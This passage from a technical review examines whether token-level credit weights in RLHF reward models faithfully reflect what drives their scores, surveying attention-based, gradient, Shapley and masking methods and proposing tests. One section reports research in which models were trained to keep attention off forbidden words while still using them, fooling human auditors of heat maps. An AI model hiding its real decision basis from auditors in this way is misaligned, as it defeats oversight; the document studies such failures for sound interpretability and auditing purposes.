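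Chan and colleagues also tried attention weights from the policy on the film reviews. These did slightly better than uniform weights and about as well as the sparse reward, though the runs overlapped a lot. The reward model's attention did better than either, which suggests that it carries some information about the reward in this task. In a separate dialogue test, an automatic judge preferred responses from the policy trained with Attention Based Credit over those from the sparse-reward policy 69 percent of the time, but uniform rewards might also have produced much of that advantage.

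### Training a reward to match the weights

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, used weights to change the reward model itself. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, takes the weights from the world model mentioned earlier, which predicts how a robot's state will change and uses no preference data. The world model's attention, averaged over layers, gives each step a weight α_t. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps most useful for predicting what happens next are also the ones people attend to when they judge the behaviour.

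The reward model gives each step a reward r_t, and these add up to a total G for the segment. Training minimises

L = L_pref + λ × (average over t of (r_t − α_t G)²).

L_pref is the usual loss on the comparisons. The second term pulls each step's reward towards its weight's share of the total, with strength λ.

The preferences in the experiments came from hand-written reward functions instead of people. On six robot-arm tasks, policies trained with Hindsight PRIOR had an average normalised success rate of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. Verma and Metcalf then set every weight to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, and kept the rest of the loss. This uniform version did about as well as PEBBLE, sometimes slightly better, but learned more slowly than the version with attention weights. In this case the pattern of the weights helped, not just the extra loss term.

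Training could, in principle, make the weights accurate by changing the reward model to fit them. The segment's score is a sum of rewards, and each reward depends only on the current state and action, so dropping a step from the sum changes the score by exactly r_t. If the second term of the loss fell to zero, r_t would equal α_t G, and the weight would be exactly that step's share of the total.

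The rewards are unlikely to match their targets exactly, however. The world model might assign the moment when a gripper touches a handle a weight of 0.3 in one segment and 0.05 in another. If both segments have a total of 10, the targets are 3 and 0.5, but the same state and action can have only one reward. All the targets in a segment also have the same sign, so rewards that match them can't distinguish a helpful moment from a harmful one in that segment. Using the weights as an explanation would require comparing α_t with r_t / G on segments that weren't used in training.

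The extra term also removes some of the ambiguity described earlier. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the preferences unchanged, but it changes how well the rewards match the weights, unless the weights are uniform. The shares therefore become more definite because of the extra term, not because of any information in the comparisons.

Verma and Metcalf also made λ so large that the preferences had almost no influence. The policy then learned nothing useful, and they concluded that the targets are "not task specific". A reward of zero at every step matches any set of weights perfectly, which may partly explain why the policy learned nothing useful.

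*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) describes an earlier version of the method that avoided some of these problems. Its loss compares the attention weights with the softmax of the rewards, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward. The method also uses a second set of weights, from a classifier that takes both trajectories as input and predicts which one the teacher prefers. Those weights depend on preferences, but they describe the classifier and not the reward model. In a small grid world, the combined method recovered a suitable reward from 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96.

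### Measuring the effect of a token on the score

Other methods get their weights by changing the text and checking how the score responds. *RED*, a method from 2024, scores each successive beginning of the response and gives token t the difference

r_t = R(first t tokens) − R(first t − 1 tokens).

These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the rewards. A token's reward can be negative.

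Each difference measures exactly how the score changes when a token is appended to a fragment, but a reader may want to know the token's role in the finished text. Suppose "The film was" scores 0, "The film was not" scores −0.5 and "The film was not bad" scores 0.8. "Not" then gets −0.5 and "bad" gets 1.3. But if "The film was bad" scores −1.5, deleting "not" from the finished sentence would lower the score by 2.3. A model trained on complete responses may also score the fragments unreliably.

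Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, change one token in the finished text instead. Their method, Process-to-Token, defines a token's influence as

I_i = R(E) − R(E with e_i replaced by e_∅),

where E is the list of vectors that represent the tokens, e_i is the vector for token i, and e_∅ is the vector for a null token that should carry no content. The length of the text stays the same. Computing this exactly takes one extra run of the reward model per token, so Wu and colleagues approximate it by

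I_i ≈ ∇R · (e_i − e_∅).

The gradient ∇R measures how the score changes when the token's vector changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for all tokens.

The approximation assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the null token. Suppose the score depends on one entry z of a token's vector through tanh(z), which flattens out as z grows. If z is 3 for the token and 0 for the null token, replacing the token lowers the score by 0.995. The approximation gives only 0.03, because the slope at z = 3 is about 0.01. A tester can check how common such errors are by actually replacing each token in a sample.

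Wu and colleagues applied the method to process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning for correctness. Within a step with reward R_s, token i receives

R_s + η w_i R_s, with w_i = |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|.

This adds to the step reward instead of splitting it, so the guarantee about totals doesn't apply. In a step of 100 tokens, with the usual setting η = 0.5, the average token gets 0.5 percent more than R_s. Uniform weights would therefore have almost the same effect as no token weights.

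In one published comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with a reward for correct final answers alone. Adding the step rewards raised the average to 50.6 percent, and then adding the token weights raised it to 53.8 percent. The gain from the token weights can't come from having an additional reward model, since the versions with and without them used the same one.

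But the weights that performed best discard the sign of each token's effect. If one token in a good step raises the score by 0.6 and another lowers it by 0.9, their weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the harmful token gets the larger reward. Wu and colleagues tried a signed version that keeps this information and penalises such tokens, but the trained policy's accuracy fell to 52.6. They suggest this happened because the positive and negative amounts don't balance within a step.

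The choice of null token made an even larger difference. The padding token, which fills unused space, gave 53.8. The average of all token vectors gave 52.5, a vector of zeros gave 51.4, and the marker for the end of a turn gave 50.3, slightly less than using no token weights. Wu and colleagues argue that the end marker is a poor choice because it is closely connected with whether a response is complete, which the reward model judges. They also point out that the average and zero vectors never appeared in training. Both explanations are reasonable, and the artefacts they describe also affect masking tests. The ablations give one figure per version, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

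### Shapley values

Replacing one token at a time can miss the influence of redundant parts. Suppose a response contains two apologies, and the reward model adds 1 to the score if there is at least one. Replacing either apology alone leaves the score unchanged, so each gets an influence of zero, even though removing both would lower the score by 1.

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination. Cao and colleagues divide a response into N units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. Let v(S) be the reward model's score when the text contains only the units in S and blank spaces fill the remaining positions. The credit for unit i is

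φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in the score when unit i joins the text, taken over all the orders in which the units could arrive. In the example, whichever apology arrives first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

Cao and colleagues define the empty response's score as zero, so the credits add up to the full response's score. Adding 10 to the score of every non-empty response then adds 10/N to each credit, which leaves the differences between units unchanged. Credits can also be negative. In the film review above, the method gave "moving" a credit of 4.0 and gave negative credit to parts of the phrase about disturbing scenes.

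The exact calculation needs 2^N scores for N units, or about a million for 20 units. Cao and colleagues use Owen values, which put the units in groups and, when crediting one unit, mostly add or remove the other groups whole. This needs far fewer scores, but the credits then depend on the grouping as well as the reward model. They also depend on how the model scores text with many units missing.

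Cao and colleagues report higher final rewards than the sparse and uniform methods on all three kinds of task that Chan and colleagues used. In their experiments, the uniform method scored higher than the sparse one on film reviews (7.73 against 6.86) and lower on dialogue (6.17 against 6.93). Chan and colleagues had found the opposite order on both tasks, even though Cao and colleagues built on their code. This disagreement shows that a single training comparison is weak evidence, although some of it may be explained by the fact that one group measured rewards during training and the other on test prompts afterwards.

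Some related methods measure the reward model less directly. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) starts with token credits from two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, the second of which is based on Shapley values. It then tunes a formula that turns these credits into rewards, based on how well the resulting policies perform. Because the rewards are selected for policy performance, good performance isn't independent evidence that they are faithful.

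### Weights that depend on the policy

Training should make some of a policy's choices more likely and others less likely, and which ones depends partly on the policy itself. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. GRPO applies the same A to every token in a response.

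The direction-aware method estimates how the reward would change if the policy made each sampled token more likely. It uses the reward model's gradient to estimate the value of every possible token at that position, and combines these estimates with the policy's current probabilities. The result is a number d_t, which is positive if making the token more likely should raise the reward. Each of the T tokens then gets the weight

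w_t = T × softmax over t of (A d_t / τ),

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. In a good response, the largest weights go to tokens with high d_t. In a bad response they go to tokens with low d_t, so the policy moves away from those most strongly.

If the policy has only two possible tokens at a position, and the gradient assigns the sampled one a value higher by Δ, the formula reduces to d = 2p(1 − p)²Δ, where p is the sampled token's probability and the reward scale is 1. With Δ = 1 and the same reward model and text, d is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.0002 when p is 0.99. The weight drops because the policy has little left to learn at that position, even though the token matters just as much to the score. An auditor who took a low d_t to mean that a token is irrelevant to the reward model could overlook a decisive word.

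*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's score in two stages. It first deletes single words from each sentence and measures how the score changes. It uses these changes to estimate an influence vector for each sentence, and a formula based on bargaining theory turns the vectors into shares of the total. The formula is partly meant to be fair to all the sentences, so that important ones don't get too little. If the influence vectors are at right angles to each other, each sentence's share is proportional to its vector's length. A sentence that lowers the score can then get the same share as one that raises it equally strongly.

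The second stage divides each sentence's share among its tokens. A small network gives token t a positive number a_t, and the token's weight is

c_t = a_t / Σ_k a_k.

The weights are the average of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The network that produces them learns together with the policy, while the reward model stays fixed. Training therefore selects weights for their usefulness. It doesn't compare them with how the score changes when a token changes, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be faithful.

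An automatic judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained with Attention Based Credit in 51.5 percent of comparisons, and preferred the Attention Based Credit policy in 38.0 percent. Chen and colleagues describe the benefit of splitting rewards as a kind of regularisation that spreads a noisy signal more evenly, rather than as a result of more precise credit for tokens. They also found that very fine-grained credit could make training less stable.

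### What training gains can say about faithfulness

The strongest evidence for a link between training gains and accurate credit comes from an experiment by Hu and colleagues. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter language model with several kinds of token credit, including their own weights in shuffled order. Shuffling keeps each response's weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens. The last column shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's responses to reference answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

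| Token credit | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens (GRPO) | 10.87 | 37.4% |
| Direction-aware weights | 13.35 | 49.6% |
| Direction-aware weights, shuffled | 10.73 | 32.6% |
| Process-to-Token | 10.96 | 36.4% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% |

Shuffling the weights removed the gain and made results slightly worse than with equal weights. Uneven weights alone were therefore not enough to improve training, so the positions of the weights must have contained useful information.

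In theory, accurate credit should also help. When one score applies to a whole response, the signal for each token includes the effects of all the others, which is noise for that token. Weights reduce this noise if they track each token's real effect and add to it if they are misplaced. They are therefore more likely to outperform both uniform and shuffled weights if they are at least roughly accurate. The case for their accuracy is stronger if weights from an unrelated model do worse, as the policy's own attention did in the experiment by Chan and colleagues.

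This evidence is indirect, because weights can contain useful information without being faithful. A rule that favours nouns and verbs over commas might outperform a shuffled version without using the reward model. A stricter control would shuffle weights only among similar tokens, such as nouns with nouns. Training also averages over thousands of responses, so weights that are right slightly more often than wrong could speed up learning but still often be wrong about the single response an auditor wants to understand. For direction-aware credit, the experiment provides evidence about the reward model and the policy together.

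Suppose faithful weights would win three quarters of such comparisons, and weights that merely favour content words would win half. A win would then multiply the odds that the weights are faithful by 1.5, raising a 50 percent probability to only 60 percent, which leaves substantial doubt.

A failure to improve training is also weak evidence that credit weights are unfaithful. RED's credits are exact differences between scores, yet the policy trained with them did worst in the table. Process-to-Token improved training in mathematics but made little difference here. Such failures may come from the training algorithm, the scale of the rewards or the kind of task.

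The reward model's own score is the better measure for testing whether weights are faithful, while human judgement is better for deciding whether to use the policy. If a reward model favours long responses, for example, faithful weights may help the policy learn to write them sooner. The reward model's score would then rise faster while people liked the responses less. As Chen and colleagues note, splitting a reward can't correct a misspecified reward model.

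Testing a credit weight through training also takes a lot of compute, because each version of the weight needs its own training run, preferably several. Changing one phrase and scoring the response again takes only one extra run of the reward model.

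## Testing by changing the weights themselves

A more direct test, which also takes less compute, is to keep the input fixed, change the weights inside the reward model and measure how far the preference margin moves. In Preference Transformer this needs no extra training and only a few multiplications, because the rewards that the weights multiply stay the same. If the margin hardly moves, the weights can't explain much of the preference. A large change shows that the weights matter, but a tester still has to work out what the largest one means.

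Suppose people preferred the earlier three-step segment, with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2, to one with a reward of 0.3 at every step. Where a weight in the table becomes zero, the others are rescaled to add up to one.

| Change | Weights | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Largest weight moved to step 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Largest weight moved to step 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
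| All weights equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Step 2 set to zero | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Step 3 set to zero | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.075 | −0.225 |
| Weights chosen to keep the score | 0.77, 0, 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Moving the 0.6 weight to step 3 raises the score from 0.46 to 1.22, so the weights clearly affect the score. But this doesn't show that the largest weight marks the step that raised the score. The largest weight was originally on step 2, which lowers the score, as the earlier example showed.

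Every reward in the other segment is 0.3, so the segment scores 0.3 under any weights that add up to one. Permuting the weights therefore can't change the score, however uneven they are. A heat map of the weights could still highlight one step brightly.

### Shuffled and adversarial attention

Tests of this kind come from a dispute about text classifiers that began in 2019. Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They computed the vectors once, shuffled the attention weights 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. Shuffling often made little difference, even in texts where one word had a very high weight.

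Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing a classifier's prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 1 percent chance of being positive either way. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so presenting either heat map as the reason is misleading. The exception was patient records that the model classified as diabetic, where shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot, probably because a few words decided them.

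Some of the changes look small only because they are measured in probability, which barely moves when a model is very confident. In the film review, the median shuffle changed the prediction by 0.006. But going from 0.01 to 0.016 is a change of about 0.5 in log-odds, the scale of the preference margin, and going from 0.01 to 0.004 is a change of about 0.9.

The adversarial result is also easy to produce. In Preference Transformer, alternative weights give the same score if they add up to one and the weighted rewards add up to the old total. With 100 steps, these two conditions leave 98 directions in which the weights can move. The last row of the table is an example, with most of the weight on step 1 and none on step 2. We can find such weights for any segment with at least three steps, so their existence isn't evidence that the original weights are unfaithful.

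### Setting weights to zero in order

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether the highest weights at least mark the inputs that matter most to the attention layer. They used classifiers that sort documents into five or ten topics or ratings. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed.

In one set of models, the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. In 8 to 12 percent of documents, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in less than 3 percent. A high weight is therefore some evidence that a sentence matters. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed the decision, partly because several sentences can reveal the same topic.

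Serrano and Smith then removed items, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which estimate how fast the model's confidence in its decision changes as each weight changes. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order but usually more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents.

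The table shows how this can happen. To reverse the preference, we have to remove step 3, but if we chose the order of removal by weight alone, we would start with step 2.

The mixing before the attention layer made a large difference. In models without it, Serrano and Smith needed far fewer removals to change decisions, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern on film reviews, where the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 in the recurrent network and 0.65 in a simpler one that processes each word separately. Preference Transformer has a whole causal transformer before its final attention layer, so it resembles the models in which attention did worse.

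### Weights the model would never produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them. The model learned its weights along with the rest of its parameters, while the adversarial search found new weights for each text separately. The average film review in the data had 179 tokens, which the model combined into a single number, so many sets of weights were bound to give the same answer.

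Pasted-in weights may also be impossible for any input to produce. In Preference Transformer, the vector x_t determines both a step's reward and the key used to compute its weight. An input that moved the 0.6 weight to step 3 would probably change the rewards too, so the score of 1.22 may describe a state the model never reaches. Softmax also never produces a weight of exactly zero. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

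This objection makes it hard to treat a changed margin as a prediction about real inputs, but it matters less when the score doesn't change. If the weights are uneven and no permutation changes the score at all, the rewards must all be equal, so no other weights could change the score either. To make the test more realistic, a tester can use weights that the model computed for other segments of the same length, though the model may never have produced them with these rewards.

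Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that train new models instead. They first set all the attention weights equal and retrained the network. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for predicting diabetes but barely changed for sorting news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that the news data could not help settle the dispute, because attention does not explain a model's predictions on a task that doesn't need it.

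They also trained a single adversarial model to match the original's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention as different as possible. On four datasets, the adversarial models were about as accurate as the original despite clearly different weights, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. But on most datasets, the predictions matched less well as the weights moved further from the original's, and the weights could move much less freely than the search over individual texts had suggested.

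The original weights still seemed to contain information that the adversarial ones lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network, which processes each word in isolation, and forced it to use weights from the other models. On film reviews it reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. On anaemia records, however, the original and adversarial weights did equally well. The result suggests that ordinary training puts attention on informative words, but, as with weights that speed up a policy's training, it doesn't show that the original model relied on those words.

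### Attention trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can compute misleading weights by itself. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − m),

where m is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This teaches the model to put little attention on those words, but doesn't stop it from using them.

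One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, which the researchers had selected so that words revealing gender would help. A recurrent network was 96.4 percent accurate with the gender words and 93.3 percent without them. With the penalty, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3 to 0.08 percent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent, so the model must still have been using gender.

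Three graduate students then looked at heat maps and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66 percent of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They also rated the manipulated heat maps almost as trustworthy as the original ones (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4).

In one task, a network had to identify a person's gender from pronouns. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, the network still got more than 99 percent of the answers right, because it had moved the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. A simpler network couldn't pass information between words, so it made the pronouns' vectors larger to compensate for their small weights.

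Preference Transformer could do the same by giving a step a small weight and a large reward, like step 3 in the example. Ordinary training has no penalty that encourages such weights, so the experiment shows that they are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur. Even so, an auditor can't rule out that a reward model favours length, for example, just because the relevant tokens have low weights.

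### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a part of the input helped or hurt. Liu and colleagues designed a test of whether an explanation gets this right, in which they remove the part of the input with the largest weight, ignoring sign. If that weight is positive, the model's confidence in its original answer should fall. If the confidence rises instead, the explanation has the wrong polarity.

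Raw attention failed this test in 31 percent of cases on restaurant and shop reviews, 28 percent on news articles and 40 percent on questions about pictures. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the failures to 2, 3 and 6 percent. Using only the gradient's sign gave failure rates of 16, 18 and 27 percent, and using only its size gave 15, 7 and 25 percent. The sign therefore explains only some of the improvement. The gradient's size also helps by changing which part ranks highest.

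The three-step segment fails the polarity test because removing step 2 raises the score. Multiplying each weight by its gradient doesn't fix this if we treat the weights as free to change independently. The gradient is then the reward r_t, and the product for step 2 is still positive: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. As the earlier example showed, such products depend on the arbitrary zero of the reward scale.

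The earlier formula for the effect of removing a step doesn't have this problem. Without its division by 1 − w_t, and with the sign reversed, it becomes

w_t (r_t − score),

which gives −0.09, −0.22 and +0.31 for the three steps. For the segment that people rejected, the signs have to be reversed, because anything that raises its score narrows the margin.

### Attention in larger transformers

Most of the 2019 experiments used small classifiers with one or two attention layers. A reward model built on a modern language model has dozens of layers, and changing the attention in an early layer also changes the queries, keys and values in every later one.

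In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran this kind of test on language models with up to three billion parameters. In every layer, they added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, but the predictions of two models didn't improve or get worse. A third model showed preliminary signs of harm, and a fourth had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out.

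This is only weak evidence that attention doesn't matter. The average weight on such a token in one model rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The researchers also checked the increase at a distance of 5 tokens, but many of the tests that found no effect involved words 40 to 90 tokens away.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention with the effects of changing internal values in a transformer trained on a number theory problem. The researchers replaced these values at one position at a time and measured the effect. The position for the prime number 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention in the head they report. The position for 11 was among those with the most attention but wasn't among the ten with the largest effects. Prime positions did matter as a group, as the attention weights indicated.

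In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that attention weights can help identify which parts of a text influenced a model's answer, in models with up to eight billion parameters. Averaging the weights over all heads was a poor guide, especially in Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. The researchers then learned a separate coefficient for each head by removing parts of the text 32 times in each of 2,000 examples and fitting the coefficients to the effects. On new texts, the weights combined using these coefficients predicted the effects of removals about as well as a method that runs many removals for every text.

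The attention weights in these models therefore contain information about influence, but researchers had to run experiments to find out which heads to trust. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach for images.

The results also depend on the task. *ICE* (2026) tested seven language models and scored each explanation by a win rate, where anything below 50 percent means the explanation is misleading. Attention in a Llama 3.2 model scored 86 percent on a test of logical inference but 53 percent on short film reviews. Attention in GPT-2 scored 44 percent on long reviews. In the three models where the researchers compared the explanations with human judgement, agreement with people had almost no correlation with faithfulness.

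Naim and Asher (2024) still defend attention as an explanation in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, arguing that the formal case against it is wrong. They separate out the part of the attention that affects the output and report that this part has a causal role in predictions. This is compatible with the other results, since they concede that the raw weights need processing first. None of these experiments used a reward model, so they give a reason to test a reward model's weights but don't show what that test would find.

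### Running the tests on a reward model

A tester should first check that the weights are part of the formula for the score, because the test is uninformative if they only divide up a finished score. With Attention Based Credit, the tester would have to change the attention inside the reward model's last layer and recompute the score.

For ArmoRM, the tester can permute the gate's 19 weights and recompute the margin. If one response beats the other by 0.02 on every objective after the verbosity correction, the margin will be 0.02 whatever the weights are. The weights affect the margin only when the gap between the responses varies across objectives.

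For Preference Transformer, a tester can start by **permuting the weights** about 100 times for each pair and recording the change in the margin. The average score over all permutations is the plain average of the rewards, r̄, and the standard deviation is

√[Σ_t (w_t − 1/H)² × Σ_t (r_t − r̄)² / (H − 1)],

where H is the number of steps. In the example the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.37. A large change shows that the score depends on which steps get the weight. A small change can mean that the weights are nearly uniform, that the rewards are nearly equal or both, so it helps to report the two sums separately. Either way, the pattern of weights did little to decide that preference.

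**Flattening the weights** means setting each one to 1/H. The effect of the original weights relative to flat ones is

score − r̄ = Σ_t (w_t − 1/H)(r_t − r̄).

This difference is positive if the high weights tend to fall on steps with high rewards. In the example it is 0.46 − 0.70 = −0.24, so the weights lower the score. A difference of zero doesn't prove that the weights are irrelevant, because their effects can cancel. Weights of 0.65, 0 and 0.35 give the same score as flat weights, 0.70, but swapping the first and last weights would raise the score to 1.30.

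**Setting weights to zero by rank** shows whether the highest weights mark the steps that matter most. The tester removes the step with the highest weight, then the next one, and plots the margin after each removal. Removing steps in random order and in order of w_t (r_t − score) provides a useful comparison. If the margin falls sharply when the top steps of the preferred segment are removed, those steps supported the preference. If it rises, they worked against it. If it doesn't change, the top step's reward may equal the segment's score, so that removing the step has no effect even if its weight is 0.6.

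The tester must rescale the remaining weights after each removal, because otherwise the change in score depends on any constant added to the rewards. Without rescaling, removing step 2 lowers the score from 0.46 to 0.40. If we had added 10 to every reward, which changes no preference, the same removal would lower the score from 10.46 to 4.40. The tester should also decide in advance where to rescale, because each w_t is an average over the attention from every step. With the three sets of attention weights given earlier, removing step 2 and rescaling within each set gives a score of 1.04, while doing the same to the average gives 1.00.

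**Retraining with uniform weights** tests something different because it produces a new model. The tester replaces the softmax in the final attention layer with 1/H, keeps the rest of the network and trains it on the same comparisons. The tester needs to repeat the training from several random starting points because Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights on some data varied a lot between training runs.

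If the new model predicts people's preferences worse on comparisons it hasn't seen, uneven weights help the network learn those preferences, but the weights for any particular segment may still be a poor explanation. If it predicts them just as well, the network didn't need the weights to fit the data. In that case, permuting the original model's weights may still change its scores a lot, but the weights would reflect how one training run happened to divide the score between weights and rewards.

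## Testing by masking or deleting parts of the input

A tester can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. The usual perturbation test removes the parts of a response with the highest credit weights, runs the whole reward model again and measures how far the preference margin falls. The measured change includes indirect effects, such as a robot's fall lowering all its later rewards. The test also works for weights that only divide up a finished score. Its weakness is that removing parts of a response also changes it in ways the tester didn't intend.

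### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two now-standard measures for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the tester removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how much it falls when the tester removes everything else.

For a preference pair, the margin is a better measure than the probability, which hardly moves when the model is already confident. An average of probability changes over many pairs would mostly reflect the pairs that were close to begin with. Let A be the preferred response, B the other one, and T the parts of A with the highest weights. Then

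comprehensiveness = [R(A) − R(B)] − [R(A without T) − R(B)]

sufficiency = [R(A) − R(B)] − [R(T alone) − R(B)].

If the weights are faithful, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small. B's score cancels in both formulas, and so does any constant added to every score. Because some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, it's worth checking the definition before comparing numbers.

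The rejected response needs its own test. If its weights mark the parts that contributed most to its score, removing those parts should raise the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Removing parts from both responses at once is harder to interpret, because the two changes in score can cancel.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" for a much weaker check of whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods that guarantee this sum pass trivially, even if they credit the wrong tokens.

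### Setting up the test

Before looking at any results, the tester has to choose the unit to remove, what to replace it with, how much to remove and what to compare the result with.

Single tokens are the finest unit for text, but they are often fragments of words, and removing one from a phrase may leave the phrase's meaning intact. Cao and colleagues allow tokens to be grouped into grammatical phrases, because calculating credit for every token in a long response takes too long. When ranking phrases, it makes sense to average their token weights, because adding them up favours long phrases. In the clips that Preference Transformer scores, each time step lasts 0.03 seconds and is nearly identical to its neighbours, so blocks of ten or twenty steps make more sense than single steps.

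Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove a token: cutting it out, replacing it with a special mask token, replacing its vector with zeros, blocking all attention to it, and averaging the model's predictions over likely replacement words from another language model. They removed random tokens in each way and measured the accuracy of two kinds of classifier. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy the least. In one case, using zeros reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than using the mask token, even though the same tokens were removed.

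Many reward models come from language models that have no mask token. Testers can still block attention or insert the padding token, as Wu and colleagues did with the padding token in Process-to-Token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, a 2026 evaluation, describes another option, swapping each token for plausible alternatives.

DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and averaged the results. Reporting the result for each percentage as well helps, because weights can be accurate for the top few tokens and no better than random further down.

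*Noiser* (2025) objects that removing a fixed set of tokens treats them all alike, even if one has ten times the weight of another. It uses a softer test that masks parts of the input at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. But this test keeps more text when the weights are larger, which can distort comparisons. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that random scores did better than attention on the soft sufficiency test for film reviews, 0.132 against 0.052 (higher is better). The random scores were larger on average, so the test kept about 80 words with them and only 17 with attention. Any comparison between two sets of weights has to remove the same amount of text for both.

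The most important comparison is with removing random parts of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over ten random draws. The words in the random parts should also be as grouped or scattered as those in the chosen parts, because a response stays readable after losing one whole sentence but not after losing the same number of scattered words.

Leave-one-out ranking gives an idea of how far the margin can fall. The tester removes each part alone, records the fall in the margin and ranks the parts from largest fall to smallest. This takes one run of the reward model per part. Leave-one-out has an advantage over other rankings because it uses the same operation as the test. A gradient ranking is much faster but can miss a part whose effect has levelled off.

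Even the tokens picked by leave-one-out may produce a much smaller fall than the largest possible one. Hase and colleagues drew sets of tokens at random, tested each and kept the best. With the same number of runs, this random search beat LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple model to the effects of many removals, in 9 of 10 comparisons of sufficiency.

### A worked case

In an example with invented numbers, a reward model scores one response 2.0 points higher than another. A tester removes 40 of the higher-scoring response's 200 tokens, choosing them in three ways.

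| Tokens removed | Margin | Probability | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 | – |
| Highest credit weights | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Random | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| Highest by leave-one-out | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.6 |

Removing random tokens lowers the margin by 0.4, so the fall of 0.3 is not evidence for the weights. They do no better than chance at finding the tokens that matter to this preference.

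The last row shows that some tokens have a large effect on the margin, but the weights don't rank them highly. If no set of 40 tokens had lowered the margin much, the preference might have depended on the response as a whole, and no ranking could have done well. On a scale from random (0) to leave-one-out (1), the weights score (0.3 − 0.4) / (1.6 − 0.4) = −0.08.

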